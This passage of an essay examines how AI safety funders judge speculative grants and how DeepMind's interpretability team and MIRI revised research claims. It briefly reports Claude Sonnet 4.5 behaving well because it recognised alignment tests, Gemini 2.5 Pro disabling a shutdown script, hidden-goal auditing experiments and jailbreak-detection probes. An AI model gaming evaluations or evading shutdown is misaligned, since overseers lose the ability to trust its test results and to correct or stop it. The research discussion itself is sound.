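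The table also assumes that the funder recognizes every hit. Suppose it notices only 30% of them, because the rest are things like a conversation inside a company or a research direction that someone dropped. After 29 grants with no visible hit, the odds in favor of the lower rate are then only 2 to 1, and it takes about 100 such grants to reach 12 to 1.

Hidden failure causes the opposite error. Suppose the funder notices every hit, but 5% of the misses also look like hits because they attract users and money. If the true hit rate is 2%, a hundred grants produce two real hits and about five false ones. The funder sees about seven successes, which is a respectable record when most grants are expected to fail. About 70% of those apparent successes did nothing.

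### Attempts to count the hits

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 to anyone who would test Karnofsky's idea on other foundations' records. He worried that hits-based giving with poor selection would amount to random giving. One version of the test would have been to add up the biggest successes of the ten largest foundations of 1975 to 2000 and divide by everything the foundations spent.

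A later version of the test had more safeguards against bias. A volunteer would choose five funders that made speculative grants and five that preferred proven programs, pick four grants from each, and remove the funders' names before two judges ranked the 40 grants. The volunteer would have chosen only among each funder's ten largest grants, so the test might have missed the small, early, speculative grants that Karnofsky cared about most. Wildeford gave up the project in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000.

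Manifund gives budgets to individual "regrantors," who choose AI safety projects to fund. Its *Regranting in 2026* argues that "a few successes can prove the value" of the whole program, since the biggest successes do most of the good. Its main example is the $143,000 that four regrantors gave in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with another organization, Resolution, and won a $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that if its early grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that all its regrantors had spent.

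If one grant did more good than the whole program cost, and none of the others did serious harm, the program was worthwhile however many of them failed. But Manifund measured the good by how much money a later funder gave. That $160 million is a cost of the next stage of work, so it doesn't measure the benefit. It does show that a better-resourced funder thought highly of the group after its own investigation. That is evidence in the group's favor, though it is weaker than it looks if the two funders share advisers and assumptions.

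Manifund's other examples are also mostly cases of adoption. They include a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge that became standard in one subfield, and software that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. The example closest to an effect on deployed systems is Apollo Research, which has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, but Manifund acknowledges that Apollo already had $2 million from other funders. Manifund was raising money when it published the list, and it chose the examples in hindsight, with help from an AI system that ranked past grants. However, it links to a full record of its grants, so a skeptic could count the unsuccessful ones.

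### A review of 23 grants

The most useful public attempt to check a whole set of speculative grants is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), which covers the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched briefly for each one on Google and on two forums where people in the field post their work, then compared what he found with the purpose of the grant. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because he saw a conflict of interest.

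| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. The outcomes of six others are unknown, so the true share is between 48% and 74%. Those six received 36% of the money, more than any other outcome group.

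These are judgments about whether grantees did what they were paid to do. One grant gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which was uncertain and hard to measure. He rated a $50,000 grant to a community center in Moscow as successful as expected, based largely on the organizer's own account.

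The method also favors people who leave traces online. At first Sempere took an absence of traces as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he discovered unpublished or hard-to-find work. He thought that grantees with experience in the same kind of work had done much better. That may be true, but experienced people also tend to be more visible. In the later discussion, he said that researchers with vague plans seemed to have done worse, but warned that he might be calling their plans vague because they had failed.

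People drew opposite conclusions from the table. Sempere was at first disappointed by the success rate, which he put at 30 to 40%, though the closest match in his figures is the 6 grants that beat expectations out of the 17 he could judge. He then thought the rate might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter first thought that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. Another wrote that grants in a hits business matter mainly through the rare extreme success, for which the table has no row. The counts would be the same if one grant had produced 99% of the value, and that grant could be among the disappointing ones. Because no target was stated in 2018, the result could not show whether the fund had been too cautious, too bold or about right.

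Sempere kept his assessments of individual grants private, apart from two examples. He expected some grantees to find a public verdict unfair or stressful. Most had taken risky bets in good faith, and people might mistreat those who had produced nothing. His judgments were also speculative, and a mistake could harm someone. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and some found it at least somewhat useful.

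Those are good reasons, but without publication, other funders and applicants could not learn from the cases or correct them, and nobody else could check the ratings. A compromise would be to publish the verdicts of grantees who consent. At least one offered to have his published, though people who expect a good verdict are more likely to consent. The director of the organization that ran the fund welcomed the review and suggested paying $2,000 for any review that forum readers rated highly, whatever it found.

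### The dispute over written criteria

In 2025 the former head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a group that lobbied Congress on AI safety, complained that the field's big funders choose grants by intuition. He meant the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. CAIP had asked all five for money, and by the time he wrote, it had shut down for lack of funding. He also believed that funders favored researchers over advocates like himself. So he had a personal stake, but he printed the funders' rejection letters, so others can judge them.

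Before CAIP, he spent five years helping about 30 counties distribute money for homelessness services. Applicants received points under a published scoring guide, such as up to 8 for providing as many apartments as they had pledged and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted. He wanted AI safety funders to do the same, and to let staff overrule the total if they explained why in writing.

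His complaint that funders apply no formal criteria is too broad, as his own account shows. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for its AI governance grants, including the applicant's theory of change, track record and cost-effectiveness. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from −5 to +5 and at one point approved those that averaged above 2.9. But nobody had published what an application needed to score +3, or how Open Philanthropy weighed its six considerations. In its letter to CAIP, Open Philanthropy cited doubts about the group's political skills and an "especially high bar" for lobbying groups, but didn't define that bar.

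Some outside evidence about Longview's methods comes from *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023), an assessment of a Longview fund written for Giving What We Can, which advises donors. Townsend saw questionnaires for grantees and a standard investigation form covering the theory of change and possible harms, and he could usually follow the reasoning. But he saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded, so his report offers little evidence about rejections, which CAIP's head had complained about. Giving What We Can had also started the fund, which makes the evaluation less independent.

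Funders and commenters had several replies to the demand for scoring guides:

- One grantmaker worried that applicants would game the criteria. If a funder counted meetings with Congress, groups would hold hundreds of pointless ones. CAIP's head answered that funders could also score the quality of the meetings.
- A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and said the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. The homelessness program answers the first point but not the second.
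- Another said that correct cost-effectiveness estimates were so difficult that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guesses.
- Several said that funds were short of staff, because few competent people want to make grants full time and checking a candidate's judgment takes a lot of work.

A more serious objection is that a scoring guide can screen out unusual ideas. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, argues in *Hits-Based Giving* that decisions by consensus are easier to defend but "filter out distinctive, unusual ideas". Suppose a guide gives up to 10 points each for the size of the best outcome, neglect by other funders, track record, evidence and expert support. A solid project that scores 7 on everything gets 35 points. An unusual one that scores 10 on the first two and 3 on the rest gets 29 and loses, though it is the kind of project a hits-based funder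 wants.

Averaging the managers' scores has the same flaw, even without a guide. A project that gets +3 from all four managers averages above 2.9, while one that gets +5 from one manager and +1 from the other three averages 2.0. The fund's managers seem to have known this, since one wrote that they give strong weight to a single colleague's excitement.

The objection is to adding up points, and a funder can write down its criteria without doing that. It could fund any project that scores 10 for its best outcome and passes a check for possible harm, or let each officer award a few grants a year regardless of total score. An officer who overruled the score would write a paragraph explaining why, which would leave a dated record of what she saw in the project.

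The argument that funders can't learn from results is also a problem for CAIP's head. He wrote that malaria programs can improve by trial and error because they see how many people fall ill, while AI governance has almost no such feedback. But the homelessness guide worked because judges could count beds and incomes. Without results to check against, a funder could score alignment grants for ten years and never find out whether it had given points for the right things. The scores would make its decisions more consistent and easier to explain to applicants, but would improve them only if someone compared the scores with outcomes.

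### How funders decide in 2026

Coefficient Giving dominates the field. In a May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it said it expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year and that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year.

Coefficient Giving's current principles are stricter in one respect than those Karnofsky described in 2016. It still does not require strong evidence, but it says it tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and outputs that others can inspect, and turns a project down if it isn't sure what success would look like. Staff assess how important, neglected and tractable a problem is, compare the best and worst plausible outcomes, record forecasts and check the expected return against a minimum. For technical alignment work, the written assessments include interviews with outside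 experts, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a description of placements for trainees on that team.

A clear definition of success helps only if someone later checks whether the grant met it. Coefficient Giving says its staff have spent over a decade learning from the impact that past grants did or didn't have, partly through private information about grantees, but it gives no example of an AI grant whose results changed its approach. The hits it describes in other programs include protein-design research that helped win a Nobel Prize and campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. The disappointments include gene-drive research against malaria, which has not yet saved any lives, and a mostly unsuccessful push for pandemic funding. None of these examples is about AI alignment, though it is one of the funder's largest areas of work.

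A commenter on the recruiting post thought, without arguing the point, that the funder's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight, and wanted a public account of what had gone wrong. The case still shows that adoption can be a poor measure of a safety grant. OpenAI has become one of the world's leading AI companies, but people who agree on that still disagree about whether funding it made AI safer.

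Another commenter, who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, said that the fund hires people temporarily, gives them a month or two to investigate, and lets them move millions of dollars on common-sense judgments. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same. A Coefficient Giving staff member replied that good organizations can lack money for several reasons, including a return below the funder's minimum or a long queue for investigation, and that he sometimes knew specific things that made him less keen on a grantee. A third person pointed out that the other fund would benefit from hearing those things. If funders keep what they learn to themselves, more than one may fund the same failure.

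Smaller funders rely more openly on individual judgment. Manifund looks for regrantors with good taste, spare time and access to promising projects, and gives more money to those who do well. *Our grantmaking process*, from a fund whose managers had backed Miles's videos, compares the fund with a hedge fund or a venture capital firm and counts what a grant may teach funders as part of its value. That is reasonable, but it gives the fund a duty that ordinary charity does not have, because a failed project teaches funders something only if someone records why it failed and tells the people who might fund the next one.

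### Long odds and complexity

None of these funders relies much on complexity. Karnofsky used the word "complex" twice in 2016, once for grants whose case is hard to summarize and once for macroeconomic policy. Both times he meant that an issue was hard to explain to outsiders, and he drew a conclusion about how much to publish. The word does not appear in Coefficient Giving's current principles or recruiting post, or in Manifund's appeal. Manifund's appeal does not mention emergence either, except in the name of another funder, Emergent Ventures.

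In these documents, funders argue that the evidence for a project is thin, that most projects will disappoint, and that a few will succeed enough to make up for the rest. Townsend also cites practical obstacles: experts often disagree about whether a grant is positive or negative, the field has no agreed measures, and most of the work is too new to have a track record. These are only the few documents that funders chose to publish, and applicants may well write about complexity more often in proposals that stay private.

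If someone says that a project has a 10% chance of a large success, the results of a set of such projects can show that the estimate was wrong, whereas saying that a project's effects are too emergent to predict gives no probability to test. But citing long odds can protect a funder from being proved wrong just as well as citing complexity if the funder never says what counts as a success, how often it expects one or how large one should be, and looks only at its successes.

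The foundation with 40 grants could avoid this by defining a hit and predicting its hit rate at the start. It might count a grant as a hit if a large developer changed or withheld a model because of the work it paid for, and predict that 10% of its grants will be hits. If the foundation then finds no hits, the result favors a 2% rate over the predicted 10% by 30 to 1, assuming it would notice every hit. The ratio falls to 15 to 1 if it would notice 80% of hits, and to less than 3 to 1 if it would notice only 30%.

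The foundation could learn much more from the grants it has already made by tracing their results more thoroughly. With only 30% of its hits visible, it would need about 140 grants to learn as much as it could from 40 fully traced ones. At $1 million each, the extra 100 grants would cost about $100 million. Following up costs far less, since Townsend and a colleague spent only about ten researcher-days on each funder they assessed. Sempere also found missing work by contacting people after his searches had turned up nothing.

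## Two alignment agendas whose impact claims met evidence

Tracing what became of a grant is worth the effort only if someone gives up a claim when the results go against it. This has happened publicly in two well-known AI alignment research programs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from a method it had spent much of 2024 on, after a method that needs less compute beat it in a test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field, announced in 2020 that its main research program had largely failed.

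### What reading a model's internals was supposed to achieve

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of an AI model's internals to find out how it reaches its answers. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation. Training produced those calculations, so even the model's developers don't know what most of the numbers mean. According to Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year, a "circuit diagram" of a model could let researchers predict how it would act in new situations, and recognizing concepts in its activations could let them detect deception even when the model's behavior looked safe.

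The earlier list of hopes, *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* (Nanda, 2022), was much longer. Its roughly twenty entries included better predictions of how future systems will behave and audits that would catch a deceptive model. Nanda, who later led DeepMind's interpretability team, had a small discussion group rate each one out of ten. The group rated "a force-multiplier on alignment research" highest and auditing for deception second, but Nanda told readers not to take these offhand ratings seriously.

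A list like this helps a researcher choose a project, but as an impact claim it has the same weakness as the detector team's twenty ways to succeed. If one route fails, a supporter can point to another. The group's favorite is also the hardest to test, because its success would appear in other people's work. Auditing for deception is easier to test, because someone can deliberately train a deceptive model and see whether the auditors catch it.

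### The criticism of 2023

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) rejected most of Nanda's list, arguing that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. On deception, he cited a scale by the researcher Evan Hubinger with eight levels of interpretability technology, of which only the top two offer any means of dealing with deceptive models. The field had reached level two and had already found negative results at level four.

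He was most confident in his criticism of "enumerative safety", which means listing all the concepts inside a model and checking for dangerous ones. A part of the model that responds to pictures of guns might make the system dangerous, or might just let it recognize a gun. He thought the dangerous properties were high-level abilities such as hacking, which a search through small parts would miss. He also observed that researchers usually noticed a phenomenon by watching a model's behavior and looked inside only afterwards to explain it.

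In May 2023, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) set out a leading research group's hopes and acknowledged that the group's longer-term path had often been obscure. Charbel-Raphaël replied that the essay's closing pages offered little beyond a hope of lucky discoveries.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's post. He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. His argument is close to the claim that emergent impact can't be planned, and he is right about uses. But scientists who can't foresee a discovery's uses can usually still predict what an experiment should show if their idea is correct. Interpretability researchers could make such predictions in 2023, and DeepMind's team tested one two years later.

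### A test of sparse autoencoders

The method that DeepMind tested is the sparse autoencoder. It is a second network that translates a model's activations into a much longer list of entries, called latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given piece of text. It must then rebuild the original activations from the few entries that are not zero. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

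error in rebuilding the activations + penalty × number of active latents

Researchers hoped each latent would stand for one concept people recognize. One latent that DeepMind examined responded to question marks. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers couldn't check the latents against one. For a long time they graded autoencoders mainly on the two terms of the sum.

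In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and their DeepMind colleagues chose a task that matters to people outside interpretability research. A classifier had to detect users' harmful intent, even in requests hidden in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's activations using weights fitted to labeled examples. A probe takes little compute and is much simpler than an autoencoder.

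The team expected the linear probe to do at least as well as the autoencoder on familiar prompts, since it learns directly from the labels. They expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful latents should rely on the concepts that matter, while the linear probe could pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The researchers used a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some disguised with four kinds of jailbreak. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and included two jailbreaks not used in training, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of words in a dangerous text. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5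 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One latent | Could not fit even the training prompts | Below the linear probe, though close to it in some cases after extra training |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | About 0.002 lower than on the originals | 0.048 lower than on the originals |

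The prediction failed in the setting where the team expected an advantage. One possible reason, based on the last row, is that the autoencoder discarded information that mattered. If it had kept all of that information, a probe on the rebuilt activations would have done as well as one on the originals. Instead, that probe lost 0.048, ranking about one pair in twenty wrongly, compared with about one in a thousand for the probe on the originals.

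The team suspected that its autoencoders had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data. The extra training closed only about half the gap.

One result did favor the autoencoders. Their latents showed that all the harmful examples were instructions and only the harmless ones contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers removed such patterns before the final comparison. Removing them also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders.

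### How the team changed its mind

Smith and colleagues listed four possible explanations for the failure that could plausibly be used to defend the method. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts. The autoencoder might have learned the right concepts badly, missed some of them, or represented accidental patterns just as well as the relevant ones. Two of these would mean only that autoencoders needed better training. In hindsight, the researchers doubted that even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the probe. They could not determine from one failed prediction which assumption was wrong, which is the difficulty Duhem described.

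They called the result disheartening but not enough to make them change direction. Similar results from other tests persuaded them. Researchers had found negative results when they used autoencoders to make a model forget something or to steer its behavior. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran similar comparisons over many datasets. Autoencoders occasionally beat the baselines on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve the results.

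Suppose autoencoders would clearly win on 60% of suitable tasks if they were a great advance, and on 10% if they were a minor tool. One failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.90, or 0.44, and lowers a 50% belief that they are a great advance to 31%. Four independent failures lower it to 4%. The four failures here were not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda took part in both DeepMind's test and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Counting those two as one result gives 8%, still a large drop from 50%.

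*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers as the second study, describes how easily they could have reached the opposite conclusion. They repeatedly found promising results for autoencoders that disappeared once they had worked hard to find a strong baseline. They wrote that they had really wanted autoencoders to win. Comparing autoencoders with a good alternative served the same purpose as asking what would have happened without a grant when judging its impact.

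DeepMind's team decided to "deprioritise" basic research on autoencoders. It thought the field had probably overinvested in them, but it kept using them for tasks such as finding faults in datasets. The team said it might return to the research if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems. Those conditions are vague, but many organizations offer less.

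The people who made the decision had built autoencoders and had reasons to defend them. They reported their prediction in the same post as the result, so outsiders can't check when they made it, but they had little reason to invent a prediction that proved wrong. They applied a fairly definite rule that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already let researchers do something new, or at least come close to the baselines by a different route.

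Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, explains why this took so long. For six months after the first celebrated autoencoder results, the team learned little about whether the method would work. The team was reducing the reconstruction error, and nobody knew what a lower but still non-zero error meant for understanding a model. Meanwhile, more researchers were adopting the technique, so the failure nearly went unnoticed.

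### Proxy tasks in place of full understanding

The same post announced that the team had also given up near-complete reverse-engineering of models as its guiding aim. It would instead choose a goal that matters for advanced AI and then a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward the goal. Its researchers now try the simplest methods first. They aim to learn within two weeks whether an exploratory project is promising, and try to drop it if not.

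Its main example came from Anthropic, a rival developer. In Anthropic's alignment tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the misalignment rate unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoders did no better, though DeepMind's team says it would have expected them to help with this sort of problem.

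The researchers may have partly caused the 8% they measured, because the direction they subtracted might have contained something connected with misbehavior. Google DeepMind mentions this possibility but thinks it did not happen here.

In his 2023 criticism, Charbel-Raphaël predicted that if a company discovered deception in a model, ordinary prompting would probably play a larger part than interpretability. One of DeepMind's investigations fits this prediction. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, found that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified the prompt, after which the model always complied. The Sonnet case fits the prediction less well, since the researchers needed access to the model's internals. But Charbel-Raphaël had doubted that steering a model in this way counted as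 interpretability, and DeepMind's team agrees that it used the internals without explaining them.

A reader could suspect the team of lowering its goals until it could meet them. In the post, the team answers the question "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" with "Maybe?" It concedes that it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but says it still aims to make advanced AI go well.

The new position does better than a mere retreat by Lakatos's test for revisions, because it requires each project to make a prediction, such as that a certain change to the model will have a certain effect, and many of these predictions will fail. The inference from today's models to future ones remains untested. The post gives the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so scores perfectly on a benchmark while missing real strategic deception.

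### Researchers who kept the larger aim

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks, arguing that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. He also denied that work toward this goal lacks feedback, since researchers can replace part of a model with their explanation of that part and measure how much worse the model performs.

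He wrote that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest such measures, so the field uses weaker ones and has made progress on them. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, to explain how a small model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Gao's group explained behavior of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He notes that the comparison is imperfect because his group trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers took an existing model as it was.

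Gao's position is partly testable. He thinks researchers could produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, and they could tell whether they had succeeded. But he sets no date, and he considers the payoff worth the bet even though he accepts that full understanding may be impossible. The argument for hits-based giving is the same, and both raise the question of how many failures would count against them.

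One commenter doubted that anyone could define success for Gao's approach. The commenter argued that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and saw little reason to call the approach ambitious if Gao settled for good but incomplete arguments about the model. Another commenter defended Gao by arguing that simpler methods are limited, because once developers train a model against a warning signal, the model may learn to hide whatever triggered it. Understanding the model might hold up better under that training. This commenter thought researchers should judge a direction by where ten years of effort could take it.

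Ngo renewed his objection in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world, especially within ten years, and he feared that demanding such accounts steers people away from important science. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Neither offered a way to find out who was right. DeepMind had already agreed in the post that some of the field should follow curiosity and that the best discoveries may come that way.

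*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects instead that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying model internals, yet reviewers compare their results with those of methods that skip it. Work therefore survives if it beats the baseline, whether or not it produces any understanding. This risks turning the measurable step into the target. The critics still need some other sign of understanding, and Gao's replacement test is the best candidate.

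Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* also keeps the large ambition. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest as an interpretability company, is confident that people can build the necessary tools but unsure whether they will do so before superintelligent models are in wide use. Nanda himself has become less hopeful. Introducing an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin reported that the most ambitious vision Nanda once held was "probably dead".

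### Results from 2026

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the case against grading autoencoders by how well they reconstruct their data. The researchers tested four leading designs on artificial data built from known concepts. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of those concepts while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real language model, but the result shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee good concepts.

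Supporters have meanwhile narrowed their claim. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know, but argue that autoencoders are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. This distinction separates the existing negative results from the positive ones. DeepMind's team had reached much the same view, and credited the method with showing, for example, that models internally represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

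Peng and colleagues drew the distinction from existing results, so those results can't also confirm it. It needs a new prediction, for example that researchers with autoencoders will find surprises that equally skilled researchers with other tools miss. An earlier experiment offers a promising format. One group trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to find it. DeepMind's team admired this work but noted that the searchers had access to the training data, which contained some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search. A fairer test would withhold those documents and give autoencoders to only some of the teams. The result may well be close, because Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in datasets about as well with simple methods as with autoencoders.

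### MIRI's verdict on its own program

MIRI has revised its strategy several times. MIRI described its earlier phases in a 2024 update.

| Period | Main focus |
|---|---|
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning |
| From 2013 | "Agent foundations", the theory of how any goal-directed system reasons, plans and models itself |
| 2017–2020 | A new set of alignment research directions that relied heavily on engineering |
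| From the 2024 update | Policy and public communication, aimed at an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI |

MIRI later judged the third program. It called 2017 a big transitional year, in which it took on projects with much more hands-on programming, and thanked donors for letting it pursue its plans aggressively in 2018. The program aimed to find new foundations for AI that people could align. MIRI kept most of the work confidential, partly because results about building AI can be dangerous, so outsiders could not follow its progress. It had projected a budget of $6.4 million to $7.4 million for 2020.

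In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said progress had been less concrete than expected and that MIRI would look for approaches with better odds. In a passage that MIRI repeated in its summary of the year, executive director Nate Soares said more bluntly that the program had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

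Soares clearly admitted failure, but he defined it by his and Yudkowsky's hopes for the work, which nobody else could check. He cited slow progress and disappointed expectations, so there was no missed milestone that an outsider could have watched for since 2017. An agreement like the foundation's with the detector team, which names in advance a result that would end the funding, would have made the decision easier to check but perhaps no faster, because Soares and Yudkowsky knew the work better than any funder could.

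The admission is still strong evidence for a program officer. Suppose she gave the program a 20% chance of being on track, and thought MIRI's leaders would publicly admit failure half the time if it was failing but only 2% of the time if it was on track. The admission lowers her estimate to 1%, whereas silence would have raised it to 33%. Silence is informative here only because the leaders are willing to report failures. If an organization never admitted failure, its silence would leave her estimate at 20%.

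Honesty was easier for MIRI than it would be for the detector team. MIRI described its funding as good and held no fundraiser that winter, so no funding renewal depended on the news.

The verdict applied to the engineering-heavy program that had replaced theory as MIRI's main focus, but not to all of MIRI's research. Work on agent foundations continued, and the two pieces of public research that MIRI called its most interesting of 2020, Cartesian Frames and Infra-Bayesianism, were both theoretical. Theory lost its priority in 2017 and again by 2024 without any comparable judgment on whether it had worked. Ngo, who still hopes for fundamental progress, credits MIRI's generation with knowing what it has given up on, unlike many newer researchers.

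MIRI then dropped the program instead of adjusting the assumptions around it, so the change was not a revision in Lakatos's sense. Its new claim, roughly that the world needs more time than alignment research can supply, is harder to test than the engineering program was. If governments agreed to halt AI development, MIRI's new strategy would have visibly succeeded, but unless MIRI sets a date, the lack of an agreement can always mean "not yet". One reader of the 2024 update asked how confident MIRI was that a foundational research organization could make a difference in policy. A forecast with a date and a probability would have answered that question. Even an agreement would not show whether the halt had been necessary.

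### Ten failures and a quick measure

Some alignment work can be shown to fail within days. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers, meaning AI systems that carry out research themselves, mitigated ten chosen alignment failures. Because the undesired behavior already exists in a model, an experimenter can count how often it occurs before and after a fix and see at once if the fix did nothing. MIRI's program, by contrast, took more than three years to reach a verdict, which rested on its leaders' judgment.

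The quick measure covers only ten failures, each of which someone had already noticed and could describe well enough to test. Alignment researchers worry most about failures nobody has noticed. Ten is also a small sample, even for judging how a method does on similar failures. A method that works on 74% of such failures would succeed on ten in a row about one time in twenty. That calculation assumes a random sample, but these ten were hand-picked.

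Sonnet 4.5 shows a further problem, which is that passing a test is weak evidence that a fix worked if the model may have learned to recognize the test. After a fix, the chance that a model no longer misbehaves in the test is perhaps 95% if the fix worked and 90% if the model has merely learned to recognize the test, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need tests that the model can't recognize, or a way to suppress its awareness of being tested.

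A laboratory test also doesn't show whether a developer will adopt the fix, whether the fix will survive the next round of training, or whether it will cause a new fault that nobody is counting. The useful comparison for deployed safety is between releases with the fix and comparable releases without it, which is the same comparison the detector team owes its foundation.
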